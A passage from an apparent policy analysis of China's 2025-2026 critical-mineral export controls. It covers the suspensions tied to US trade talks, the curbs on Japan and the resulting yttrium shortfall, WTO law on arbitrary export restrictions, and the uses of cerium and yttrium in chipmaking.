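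On 6 November, Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China must immediately carry out its commitments, particularly on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Three days later, China extended the suspension by two months, along with the suspensions of several other measures.

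| Suspended measure | Previous expiry | New expiry |
|---|---|---|
| The six notices of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 American entities listed in April 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Clause 2 of the December 2024 notice | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The ministry announced the last of these on 24 November in a one-sentence notice dated 23 November, which Xinhua carried in *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026). None of the extensions covers the ten companies listed in June 2026.

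China did not present the extensions as a response to the Quad. The commerce ministry tied the relief for the 16 entities to the latest round of trade talks with the United States. The tariff decision, in Xinhua's *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施* (2026), cited what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington. The decision also included a warning that China was watching American plans to replace tariffs that a court had struck down and would adjust its countermeasures accordingly.

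Two months is very short for anyone planning a factory, though it suits negotiators better. The extension was part of a broader suspension of trade countermeasures while the two governments worked on a lasting deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet in November and December, before both new deadlines. China could therefore decide in January whether it had received enough in return.

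### What the trade figures show

The Ministry of Commerce does not publish how many licence applications it receives, approves or refuses, so nobody outside the government can calculate an approval rate.

The clearest trade figures are for indium, which has needed an export licence since February 2025. Over the following 14 months, China's indium exports fell by about two-thirds from the same period a year earlier, and those to the United States fell by 77%, according to customs data cited by Reuters. The US decline was steeper even though China's indium notice had not singled out the United States. Stockpiling before the controls is unlikely to explain a drop this large over more than a year.

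American imports of Chinese rare earth compounds and metals fell by almost 75% despite the truce reached at Busan. They averaged 19.3 tonnes a month in the 11 months after the deal, down from 76.8 tonnes before it, according to 商傳媒's *美中稀土停火協議展延兩個月 美進口量驟降七成五曝斷鏈風險* (2026). The article compiled foreign press reports and did not identify the original data. The United States uses thousands of tonnes of rare earths a year, so these figures probably cover only some of the metals.

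I would therefore not rely on the exact percentage, but the direction is consistent with Greer's complaint in July and with the reports of suppliers refusing orders.

 The suspension removed controls that had mostly never applied, while the April 2025 licences that were holding up shipments stayed in place.

### China's stated reasons

China gives nearly the same grounds each time. In the December 2024 notice, it cited both its national security and interests and its international obligations, such as non-proliferation (stopping the spread of weapons). The ministry used almost identical words for the ten companies in June 2026.

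The security case has some substance, since dysprosium and terbium go into the magnets of both missiles and electric cars, and several of the ten companies make military equipment. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, adds the commercial argument that clear government signals let companies anticipate changes in supply, which stabilises expectations. Chinese experts quoted in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) describe a shift towards more comprehensive, rules-based management that protects strategic resources.

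Zhou's argument is hard to reconcile with suspensions that last two months at a time and reviews whose outcome companies cannot predict. The security argument fits some controls much better than others. China kept the ban on sales to American military users throughout the truce, as one would expect if it considered those sales dangerous. But it suspended the near-ban on civilian sales of gallium, germanium and antimony after a trade deal, and Zhou called the latest extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility".

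A government can reasonably relax a security measure when relations improve, but Chinese officials have also described some of the controls as retaliation. A ministry spokesperson said the June 2026 listings responded to the Pentagon's expanded list, and in the same statement cited non-proliferation. Both motives may be real, and officials do not have to say which one decided a particular licence application.

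## China's mineral exports to Japan in 2026

Press reports connect the Quad ministers' complaint most closely with the January 2026 notice on Japan, one of the Chinese controls in force when the ministers met in Atlanta. Shalal reported the ministers' statement alongside Japan's criticism of Beijing. The dispute had also intensified eleven days earlier, when the Financial Times reported that Japan's stocks of yttrium, a rare earth used in chipmaking equipment, would last only a few months.

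### The Taiwan remarks and the notices

Takaichi Sanae, Japan's prime minister, suggested in parliament on 7 November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan's armed forces to respond in support of the United States. China, which claims Taiwan, demanded a retraction, and she refused.

On 6 January 2026, China's commerce ministry issued Notice No. 1, which took effect immediately and bans exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users or for military purposes. The next day the ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, according to the lawyers 中川, 横井 and 唐沢 (2026), in *中国による軍民両用品の対日輸出規制の概要と日本企業への影響*.

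The notice goes further than the December 2024 notice on exports to the United States. It also covers any other user or use that "could contribute to enhancing Japan's military capabilities", according to the ministry's summary (MOFCOM 2026). The ministry defined none of these terms. The Japanese trade promotion agency JETRO (2026), in *中国による日本向け両用品目の輸出管理強化措置*, warned that officials could apply the clause to materials that help a factory make weapons, even if they never end up in one. A tungsten carbide drill used to machine both car parts and missile parts would presumably be covered.

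On 24 February the ministry added the first 20 Japanese organisations to its list of barred customers and put another 20 on a watch list that it had never used before. Exporters can still supply an organisation on the watch list, but they need a separate licence for each transaction, a risk assessment and a written pledge that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The usual deadline for a decision does not apply, so an application can remain undecided indefinitely.

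The watch list includes the carmaker Subaru and TDK, a large maker of electronic components, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026). In late June the ministry added 40 more organisations across the two lists, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, according to Thomson Reuters' *China adds japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026).

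Most Japanese companies are on neither list. Under the rules, a toolmaker with only civilian customers can still buy Chinese tungsten under an ordinary licence. But by mid-January, some Chinese suppliers had raised the possibility of halting shipments to Japanese importers, according to press reports cited by the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (野村, 東城, 中島 and colleagues (2026), in *中国政府による日本向けの両用品目の輸出禁止措置について*).

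### What crossed the border

The clearest figures are for yttrium oxide. China exported 18 tonnes of it to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, down 98% from 887 tonnes in the same period of 2025, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, relayed in 凤凰网's *日媒：中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026).

A general cut in China's yttrium oxide exports cannot explain why sales to Japan almost stopped. Total exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, according to a fuller version of the Kyodo report in 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026). That implies a 2025 total of about 1,260 tonnes, of which Japan took 70%. Exports to all other countries more than doubled, from roughly 375 tonnes in 2025 to 916 tonnes in 2026, although the 2025 figure was unusually low because China had sharply cut shipments to the United States that year.

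China's exports of dysprosium and terbium to Japan stopped even earlier. The last shipments of either metal were in October 2025, just before Takaichi's remarks, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). China had no Japan-specific rule in November or December, but officials could withhold the licences that both metals already required. Two months without exports would prove little in such a small trade, but the gap lasted at least until May 2026.

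Japanese import statistics differ slightly from China's export figures. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material from all countries in the first half of 2026, down 82%, and none from China in January, February, May or June, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei. That implies some Chinese dysprosium arrived in March and April, although Chinese customs recorded no exports. It may have come through a third country, or the two customs services may classify the products differently. Japan's yttrium imports fell by 74%, to 204 tonnes. That is far more than China reported exporting to Japan, so most presumably came from other countries or through intermediaries.

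After four months without exports, China shipped 6 tonnes of gallium to Japan in May, and Japan was its only foreign customer for the metal that month (Nurmamat 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*). Six tonnes is twice what Japan produces in a year. Nurmamat also wrote that germanium exports were still on hold, but a July Kyodo report in Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, found no significant change in them. The two reports may have looked at different germanium products, and without tonnages it is hard to say which is right.

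China continued to export rare-earth magnets to Japan, but shipments were erratic. Exports to Japan fell by 52.2% in July from a year earlier, while China's magnet exports to the world fell by 3.6%, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. Exports to Japan then nearly doubled from July to August, according to figures in China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Percentage changes in the table are from the same period of 2025.

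| Material | Period in 2026 | Chinese exports to Japan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | January to May | None | The Straits Times |
| Tungsten carbide | February to July | None | News On Japan |
| Yttrium oxide | January to September | 18 tonnes, down 98% | 凤凰网 |
| Unwrought tungsten | August | Down 94.7% | China Economic Review |
| Gallium | January to May | None until April, 6 tonnes in May | Nurmamat |
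| Rare earth compounds | August | Down 48% | China Economic Review |
| Natural flake graphite | August | Down 36.5% | China Economic Review |
| Rare earth magnets | July | 111 tonnes, down 52.2% | News On Japan |
| Rare earth magnets | August | 212 tonnes, down 17.1% | China Economic Review |
| Rare earth metals | August | Down 11.2% | China Economic Review |

For comparison, China's rare earth exports to all countries fell 8.7% by weight between January and October, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

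By the time of the Atlanta meeting, the Financial Times was reporting that China had in effect blocked yttrium exports to Japan since November 2025. Customs figures indicate that only very small amounts of yttrium were shipped in that period, and that no dysprosium or terbium was exported for at least seven months. Magnets still arrived, and light rare earths, which China does not license, showed no major disruption, so the block did not apply to rare earths in general.

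### Who was hit

Japanese companies filed almost 200 documents mentioning rare earths with the Tokyo Stock Exchange in May and June, and more than two-thirds of these described actual or possible harm from the export controls, according to 中财网's *日本企业频发稀土短缺预警 供应链风险加剧* (2026). Over the previous decade, there had usually been fewer than 40 filings a month that mentioned rare earths, mostly from materials and industrial companies. Consumer electronics makers were now filing them too. In *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) took the filings as a sign that the shortage was reaching the broader economy.

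Filings like these are weak evidence of damage because companies have reason to list risks before they materialise. Citizen Watch warned in June that prolonged restrictions would affect its production and results, then told reporters that the restrictions had not yet affected either. Omron, which makes medical devices, reported little direct effect because it does not buy rare earths itself, but it may still be exposed through its parts suppliers.

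A large electronic components maker that Kyodo did not name gave the warning closest to the chip supply chain, saying it was using stock to keep production going and finding raw materials harder to buy. Japanese officials and trading executives worried that a yttrium shortage could disrupt car, defence and semiconductor production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Neither report identifies a chip plant or equipment factory that had stopped work.

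Yttrium sold for $9 a kilogram inside China in October and $1,150 to $1,175 outside it, according to Kommersant's summary of a Financial Times report (Наумова (2026), in *FT: Япония предупредила о нехватке редкоземов*). Buyers abroad were paying around 130 times the Chinese price, which is equivalent to an export tax of nearly 13,000%. The equivalent tax for gallium in Europe was 400%.

The cut affected tungsten users first. Masayoshi Matsumoto, who runs Sumitomo Electric, a major buyer, said in June that being shut out by China would "definitely" cause problems for Japanese manufacturing. His company and Mitsubishi Materials have so far replaced much of the lost supply with scrap. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70% of its tungsten from recycled material and aims to reach 100% by 2030.

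### Stocks, other suppliers and diplomacy

On 22 October, Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, denied that the country was about to run out of yttrium. His denial does not necessarily contradict the Financial Times estimate of a few months' supply, since the government may not consider that to be running out, even though it is very little for a factory.

Japan has looked for other mineral supplies in the United States, Australia and Vietnam but has not yet found enough stable sources, according to Nikkei. The government is subsidising investment and recycling, and has agreed a minerals framework with Washington that includes joint reserves. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama has said that price floors and trade measures are also under consideration. These measures could help by the end of the decade, but they do little for a company that runs out of yttrium next spring.

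Talks with Beijing had made no progress by the summer. Japan protested in January (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*), and its ambassador then repeatedly asked to meet Chinese foreign ministry officials without success. A person familiar with the discussions said Takaichi did not want to meet Xi at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen because of Chinese personal attacks on her. In May, Chinese authorities detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare earth-related products out of the country.

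Japanese officials asked the United States to persuade China to ease its export controls, and Kyodo reported that the Trump administration had asked Beijing to increase exports to Japan as well as to America. The United States has its own interest in Japan's supply because many American manufacturers depend on Japanese parts. But it was also negotiating with China over its own supply, and there is an obvious risk that it would give Japan's lower priority.

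### The military explanation

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 21 October that the controls were lawful and meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

Some of the trade pattern is consistent with restrictions aimed at military use. Kyodo described the goods whose exports stopped as mainly defence-related. They included molybdenum powder for missile components, scandium for aerospace, and a lead-antimony alloy used in both bullets and car parts. Gallium exports resumed, apparently to civilian customers.

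China's cuts in mineral exports to Japan are larger than they should be if officials were turning away only military buyers. In that case, exports should have fallen by roughly the military share of demand. For yttrium oxide, that share would have to be about 98%, but Japan also uses yttrium in chip equipment and LED screens. The cut in tungsten carbide is also too large, since Japanese car plants use it in cutting tools. Nor would a military-only restriction explain why China resumed exports of gallium, which is needed for radar and missile guidance systems, while continuing to withhold yttrium.

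The clause on "military capabilities" covers much more than weapons makers, as Beijing could point out. But almost any advanced manufacturer contributes indirectly to military capabilities, so an official who reads the clause that broadly is restricting Japanese industry in general. Suppliers' nervousness probably also accounts for part of the fall in exports, though it would explain a shortfall better than months of zero exports.

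Japan's armed forces were much the same in November 2025 as in October, when China was still selling Japan dysprosium. China's commerce ministry gave Takaichi's remarks as the reason for the January notice before it mentioned national security. Taken with the demand for a retraction, the trade figures look much more like the result of pressure on Japan to change its position than of screening for military buyers. A government may still reasonably treat a neighbour's stated willingness to fight over Taiwan as a security matter.

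The Straits Times' report suggests that China also calibrated that pressure to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that China was similarly selective with magnets, exporting record amounts in the first half of the year while restricting sales to Japan and the United States.

### The comparison with 2010

Japan had faced a similar disruption in 2010. That September, it detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands both countries claim, and Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo. In 2026, by contrast, China published a notice, but companies still could not tell from it which orders would go through.

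The 2026 restrictions are narrower than those of 2010 but have lasted far longer. An economist at Mizuho's research institute estimated that the 2010 restrictions cost Japan about 0.9% of its GDP. That seems high for such a short interruption. The economist thought the effect could be worse this time because electric cars and AI have spread rare earths through more of the economy.

Japan responded to the 2010 episode by investing in recycling and in Lynas, an Australian rare earth miner, and by joining a World Trade Organization case against Chinese export limits. Commonly quoted estimates suggest that China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% around 2010 to roughly 60% by the early 2020s. These estimates cover all rare earths, including the light ones that China has not restricted. Japan remained far more dependent on China for dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, as the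 import figures for 2026 show.

The G7, which includes Japan, has pledged to get no more than 60% of its rare earths from any one country by 2030. If members apply the limit to all rare earths combined, Japan may already be close to the target but would still be short of the metals China is withholding.

### Late November 2026

The January notice was still in force in late November, and none of the extensions China granted that month relaxed it. If the Financial Times estimate is right and Chinese shipments do not recover, Japanese factories could start to run out of yttrium in early 2027.

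## When an export restriction counts as arbitrary

The Quad ministers did not define "arbitrary", and trade law has no ready definition of an arbitrary export restriction. But it has a general ban on export restrictions, a list of exceptions, and decades of argument over whether governments were using those exceptions honestly. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers these rules. All four Quad members and China belong to it, so WTO rules are a fair place to look for a test.

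### The ban and its exceptions

Under Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government may not prohibit or restrict exports to another member, whether through "quotas, import or export licences or other measures". It may tax exports, because the ban does not cover duties. A licence that officials grant automatically generally complies with this rule, but one they are free to refuse counts as a restriction.

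The article has a narrow exception for temporary measures against a critical shortage of food or other essential goods. In an earlier case about Chinese raw materials, WTO judges decided that general efforts to conserve a resource do not qualify, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Raw Material Export Restrictions Illegal, Says WTO Appellate Body*.

Article I of the agreement, as published by the WTO, also requires equal treatment, including in the "rules and formalities" of exporting. If China makes it easier for American buyers to get a gallium licence, it must do the same for Japanese buyers.

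A government that breaks these rules can invoke Article XX, which lists ten acceptable purposes. The two that matter most for minerals are protecting life or health and conserving exhaustible natural resources. A government that restricts exports for conservation must also limit production or consumption at home. It must prove that its measure qualifies for the exception, and that the way it applies the measure does not amount to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation or to a disguised restriction on trade.

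That condition is the closest match in trade law to the Quad's phrase, although it uses "arbitrary" to describe discrimination rather than the restriction itself. Negotiators added it in 1946 to prevent abuse of the exceptions, according to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, a guide to how governments and panels have interpreted the article.

An early dispute in that guide shows that the condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In 1979 Canada seized American fishing boats in disputed waters, and the United States responded by banning Canadian tuna. A GATT panel felt that the discrimination "might not necessarily have been arbitrary", because the United States had taken similar action against Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru for similar reasons. A government can therefore single out a country after a dispute and still have a defence if it treats similar disputes alike. The United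 States lost the case on other grounds. The panel also decided that the ban was not a disguised restriction, because the United States had announced it openly. Canada objected that an announcement should not be enough, and Japan could say the same about China's published notices.

Article XX defences often fail. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, counts seventeen cases in which the defence failed because the measure was not closely enough connected to its stated purpose, and twelve in which it failed on the condition about discrimination.

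### The 2014 ruling on rare earths

China tested the conservation exception with some of the metals now in dispute. In March 2012 the United States challenged China's export restrictions on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, a metal used mostly in steel. The complaint referred to 212 customs codes and more than 30 measures, including duties, quotas, minimum prices and licensing requirements, according to *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a case summary by the US trade representative's office. The European Union and Japan brought parallel complaints. India and Australia took part as third parties, so all four Quad members had a role in the case.

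China had two defences. It argued that its export duties protected the environment and that its quotas conserved a finite resource, according to USTR.

The duties were the easier part of the case because China had promised, when it joined the WTO in 2001, to abolish export duties on all but a short list of products, and it did not deny breaking that promise. The panel decided that China could not use Article XX to excuse the breach. One panellist disagreed but still accepted that the duties were unjustified. Most WTO members made no such promise, so they can tax their ore exports freely.

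The quotas took more work. The panel found that they broke Article XI, as Raja (2014), in *WTO rules against China in rare earths dispute*, reported from Geneva. It accepted that China had a comprehensive conservation policy, but not that the export quotas were part of it. Its reasons appear in the WTO Appellate Body's *China* (2014), the report of the judges who heard China's appeal:

- Chinese companies used more than 80% of the rare earths mined in China. An export quota gives foreign buyers a reason to economise but leaves more metal for the biggest users.
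- In 2012 a large quantity meant for export went to the domestic market when foreign buyers did not take it up. If the aim had been conservation, it should have stayed in the ground.
- China had limited exports since at least 2002 but did not limit mining until 2006 or production until 2007.
- China did not show that its production cap for 2012 was below the demand it expected, so the cap may not have restricted anything.

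The panel concluded that if the export and domestic limits worked together at all, they tended to secure supplies for Chinese manufacturers. It compared the stated purpose with who got the metal, when the rules appeared and whether the domestic limits had any effect, so it did not need to know what Chinese officials privately intended. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for judging other restrictions.

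In August 2014 the Appellate Body upheld the result but corrected the panel, finding that the conservation exception does not require a government to spread the burden evenly between foreign and domestic users. China had not appealed a separate finding that it failed Article XX's opening condition. Bond and Trachtman (2016) argue that this condition's ban on discrimination is a suitable further test for a conservation policy. Under that test, much of the fairness question would still have to be considered.

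Within days, China's commerce ministry said it was disappointed but would bring its restrictions into line with the rules, according to JD Supra. China had until 2 May 2015 to comply. It abolished the quotas at the start of that year and the duties in May. It kept its limits on domestic mining and refining, which the ruling did not forbid. It also kept export licences, although by then an exporter needed little more than a sales contract to get one.

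The complainants won, but more than three years passed between the complaint and the deadline for compliance. Rare earth prices had already been falling when the case began. A similar win would come much too late for a Japanese factory with a few months' supply of yttrium.

The judges also did not consider the 2010 halt in shipments to Japan. The case was about quotas that applied to every foreign buyer, so the best-known ruling on Chinese rare earths does not settle whether China may cut off one country.

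### The security exception

China now defends its mineral controls mainly on security grounds, so a new case would depend on Article XXI. That article lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms, trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

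The part about military supply easily covers a ban on selling gallium to Japan's armed forces. To justify withholding yttrium from a civilian equipment maker, which fits that part badly, China would probably have to argue that there is an emergency.

Most of the disagreement is over the words "which it considers" in Article XXI. Disputes over Article XX have produced many precedents, as Japan's trade ministry, METI, notes in its guide to the rules, but governments avoided testing Article XXI for decades. In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia decided that panels may check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to security. It also found that political or economic differences alone are not an emergency. The United States rejects this reading. When it lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, it replied that WTO panels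 had no authority to review its security decisions.

If Washington's view is right, China can make its controls on Japan lawful simply by invoking security, and the Quad's complaint has no legal force. But without that view, the United States may have to justify its own controls on chip exports, over which China opened a WTO dispute that same month.

WTO rulings are also hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. China, Japan and Australia have joined a substitute appeals system, so a Japanese case against China could still reach a final decision. The United States and India have not joined.

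### Testing six restrictions

The GATT rules suggest asking whether an export restriction discriminates between buyers, based on Article I and the opening of Article XX, and whether it has published criteria, based on Article X. Article X requires governments to publish their trade rules and apply them in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way. The United States also relied on Article X in the rare earths case.

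The question about political disputes comes from the Quad's wording. In Delhi, the ministers objected to "economic coercion and non-market policies and practices, including arbitrary export restrictions", as The Tribune quoted them. That wording could cover a restriction that only distorts the market. In Atlanta, they wrote of economic coercion "including through" such restrictions, which makes the restriction a means of coercion. Coercion means putting pressure on another country to change its policy, so the Atlanta wording should not cover a restriction that puts no pressure on anyone.

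| Restriction | Discriminates between buyers? | Follows a political dispute? | Published criteria? | Fits the Atlanta wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's general mineral licences | Not on paper, but apparently in practice | Often, as several closely followed American measures | Factors to weigh, but no thresholds | Yes |
| China's measures on Japan | Yes, openly | Yes, over Taiwan | Very vague | Yes, best of the six |
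| Indonesia's nickel ore ban | Only between domestic and foreign buyers | No | Yes, a flat ban | Poorly |
| Congo's cobalt quotas | Only between domestic and foreign buyers | No | Mostly, based on past exports | Poorly |
| India's 2025 request to its state miner | Yes, in effect, against Japan | Not with Japan | No | In part |
| US controls on AI chips | Yes, by destination | Yes, a long rivalry with China | Technical thresholds, but discretion over licences | Arguably |

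Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports shows why "arbitrary" and "illegal" need separate treatment. Indonesia has banned these exports since January 2020 so that companies will build smelters there. The European Union complained, and in November 2022 a WTO panel ruled against Indonesia, rejecting its argument that the ban was justified by a critical shortage. Indonesia then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The ban broke WTO rules, but it applies equally to every foreign buyer, its purpose is public, and Indonesia is not demanding that anyone change their foreign policy.

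The Democratic Republic of the Congo's quotas are similar. The government divides most of the permitted cobalt exports among companies according to their past exports and reserves some for its regulator to assign. The government wants to raise the cobalt price. Congo would struggle to use Article XX's exception for commodity agreements between governments because it acted alone. The Delhi phrase "price manipulation" arguably describes this policy better than "arbitrary" does, although the ministers may have meant artificially low prices.

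India's case is more embarrassing for the Quad. In June 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Indian government had asked IREL, its state-owned rare earth miner, to suspend a 2012 agreement to supply Japan and keep the material for Indian users. A subsidiary of a Japanese trading house had been processing IREL's output for export, and it shipped more than 1,000 tonnes to Japan in 2024. China's April 2025 controls had just made Indian manufacturers worry about their supply of magnets.

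The request did badly on two of the tests because it affected essentially one foreign customer and officials made it in private, without published rules. Routing a restriction through a state company would not avoid Article XI, which also applies to state trading. But India was not trying to change Japanese policy, and IREL reportedly wanted to negotiate an amicable solution because Japan was a friendly country. The request was arbitrary in a loose sense but not coercion. It also shows how one country's export controls can lead another to hoard.

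China's general licences are harder to classify than its measures on Japan because their rules apply to every destination and screening dual-use goods is normal. The case against them depends on how officials use their discretion. Trade figures such as those for indium can suggest discrimination against American buyers, but they cannot show why officials refused a particular order.

Japan's case requires much less inference. China named the country, objected to its prime minister's remarks and cut civilian supplies along with military ones. China might try the tuna defence, since it had already banned sales to the American military. But it would have to explain which conditions in Japan justified nearly ending yttrium oxide sales there while selling more elsewhere.

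### The charge of double standards

Chinese experts responded to the Atlanta statement by criticizing the United States. According to Deng and Chu, Chen Hong of East China Normal University complained that the United States describes its own export controls as protecting national security and China's as economic coercion. Xin Qiang of Fudan University added that Washington had combined semiconductor restrictions with industrial subsidies while accusing China of undermining market rules. Zhou Mi asked who had disrupted the supply chains first.

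The better defence of the American controls is their predictability and purpose, since China also cites security for its own. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled AI chips sold to China according to published measures of their performance. An exporter can look up whether a chip needs a licence, even if it cannot be sure of getting one. The rules deny buyers the best chips in order to withhold a specific capability with military uses. China, by contrast, restricted materials for drills and LED screens after demanding that Japan's prime minister take back a statement, so a buyer can lose access to a basic input because of something its government said.

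This reply works well for Japan but less well as a general defence of American policy, because Washington has also bargained with its controls. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. The payment did nothing to reduce any security risk the chips posed. That November, as part of the truce with Beijing, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its own October controls. Chen is right on this point, since both governments were trading away measures they had justified on security grounds.

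Japan has faced a similar complaint. In July 2019 it tightened licensing for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays, months after South Korea's supreme court ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan said it was managing sensitive exports and denied retaliating. South Korea filed a WTO case, then dropped it in 2023 when Japan relaxed the controls. Japan had kept granting licences, so South Korean chip plants kept running, and the harm was much smaller than that of a year without dysprosium. Even so, Japan singled out one neighbour during a political dispute and cited security, which is very close to what it now accuses China of doing.

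Zhou's question about who started it has some force in the American dispute, where China often responded to new American controls within days. It has little force in Japan's case. Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, under rules that plainly affected China without naming it. But when China issued the January 2026 notice, its ministry complained about Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, not chip equipment.

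Xin's point about subsidies concerns the other half of the Atlanta sentence, on non-market policies. The American government has spent heavily on domestic chip plants, so its complaint has to be about the overcapacity that China's support produces, not about subsidies as such.

The charge of double standards is therefore valid against the United States and, for 2019, Japan. But it does not justify the cuts in supplies to Japan, which are arbitrary regardless of the complaining countries' own records.

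### Which restrictions the ministers meant

The ministers almost certainly meant China's export restrictions. Rubio's remark about "one country" is the best evidence, and observers on both sides read the wording the same way. The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026) described the similar sentence from May as "clearly aimed at China", and Xin said much the same about the Atlanta version.

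It is harder to say which Chinese restrictions the ministers had in mind. The measures on Japan fit best, and the timing of the ministers' language offers a little support. In July 2025 they were worried about the "abrupt constriction" of supply chains, according to ThePrint's *Quad launches new agenda, raises concern on China’s control over critical minerals* (2025). By May 2026, after China's notice on Japan, they were calling export restrictions "arbitrary". They had moved from objecting to how suddenly supplies had shrunk to objecting to the reasons for the restrictions. This is suggestive at most, because diplomats often borrow phrases from one another's statements.

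The April 2025 rare earth licences are the next most likely target of the ministers' criticism. ThePrint reported in 2025 that Chinese curbs were affecting supplies to both the United States and India, so both governments, like Japan's, had their own complaints and need not have been acting as a favour to Tokyo. The ministers probably meant the whole pattern of Chinese restrictions, with Japan as the worst and most recent case.

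There is no public drafting record to confirm this, and Rubio could speak only for the United States. The leaders repeated the phrase in Manila, again without defining it, according to the Quad's release. They may have had good reason to leave it vague. A definition broad enough to cover China's licences could also have covered India's request to IREL, and it would have raised questions about American restrictions on chip exports.

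## Where critical minerals go in chips and AI servers

An AI processor is mostly silicon. The largest chips that factories can pattern in one piece measure about 8 square centimetres, and a slice of silicon wafer that size weighs about 1.5 grams. The transistors and wiring sit in roughly the top hundredth of a millimetre.

Silicon is on the American list of critical minerals, but chip-grade silicon comes mainly from Germany, the United States and Japan, and China has not named it in any export-control notice since 2023. China's controls affect chipmaking mostly through materials that factories use up or that their machines contain. The rest of the server needs several more materials for its power supplies, capacitors and network links.

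### Polishing and etching

A chip factory adds thin films to a wafer, removes parts of them and repeats the cycle over hundreds of steps. The surface has to be almost perfectly flat before each new pattern is projected onto it, because the optics keep only a very thin layer in focus. So factories polish the wafer many times with a slurry of water, chemicals and hard particles.

The particles used to polish silicon dioxide, the glass that insulates neighbouring transistors, are often cerium oxide. Cerium oxide works fast because it bonds chemically with the glass as well as scraping it. With the right additives, polishing slows sharply at the layer underneath. Silica particles are an established alternative, but they remove glass more slowly and make it harder to stop at the right depth.

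Cerium is the most abundant rare earth. It comes out of the ore alongside the more valuable magnet metals, so refineries produce it whether or not they have buyers. China refines most of it but does not require export licences for it, as it does for seven other rare earths. ORF America's *Securing Critical Minerals at Scale* lists cerium among the minerals for producing semiconductors and yttrium among those for defence and dual-use purposes. Yttrium is one of the seven that need licences, so it is the bigger problem for a chipmaker worried about Chinese controls.

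Factories carve most patterns with plasma, an electrically charged gas that often contains fluorine. The fluorine combines with silicon to form another gas, which pumps remove. The plasma also erodes the inside of the machine. 王 (2026) explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* that particles from worn parts can fall onto the wafer and ruin chips, so equipment makers coat some parts with yttrium oxide or related compounds. The coating lasts because yttrium and fluorine form a solid that stays in place.

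Alumina, the oxide of aluminium, can replace some of the yttrium. Saint-Gobain, a French company that sells both coating powders, recommends yttrium oxide where the plasma is harshest and alumina in less exposed areas. The Japanese supplier Mitsui Kinzoku lists yttrium aluminate, which combines the two oxides, on its product page *Oxides and rare earth compounds*. One common form is about 57% yttrium oxide by weight, so using it reduces the need for yttrium but doesn't eliminate it.

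China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which yttrium is usually found with, according to an estimate by the consultancy CRU, cited by 王. Japanese companies process some of the separated material into coating powders. For 2026, Mitsui Kinzoku planned to buy yttrium in China, make the powder in Fukuoka and sell it back to Chinese equipment companies. Some of the yttrium that China withholds from Japan would therefore have been used in protective coatings for Chinese machines.

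### Metals that stay in the chip

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls the current through the silicon beneath it, and a thin insulator separates the two. The gate has more control when the insulator has a higher capacitance:

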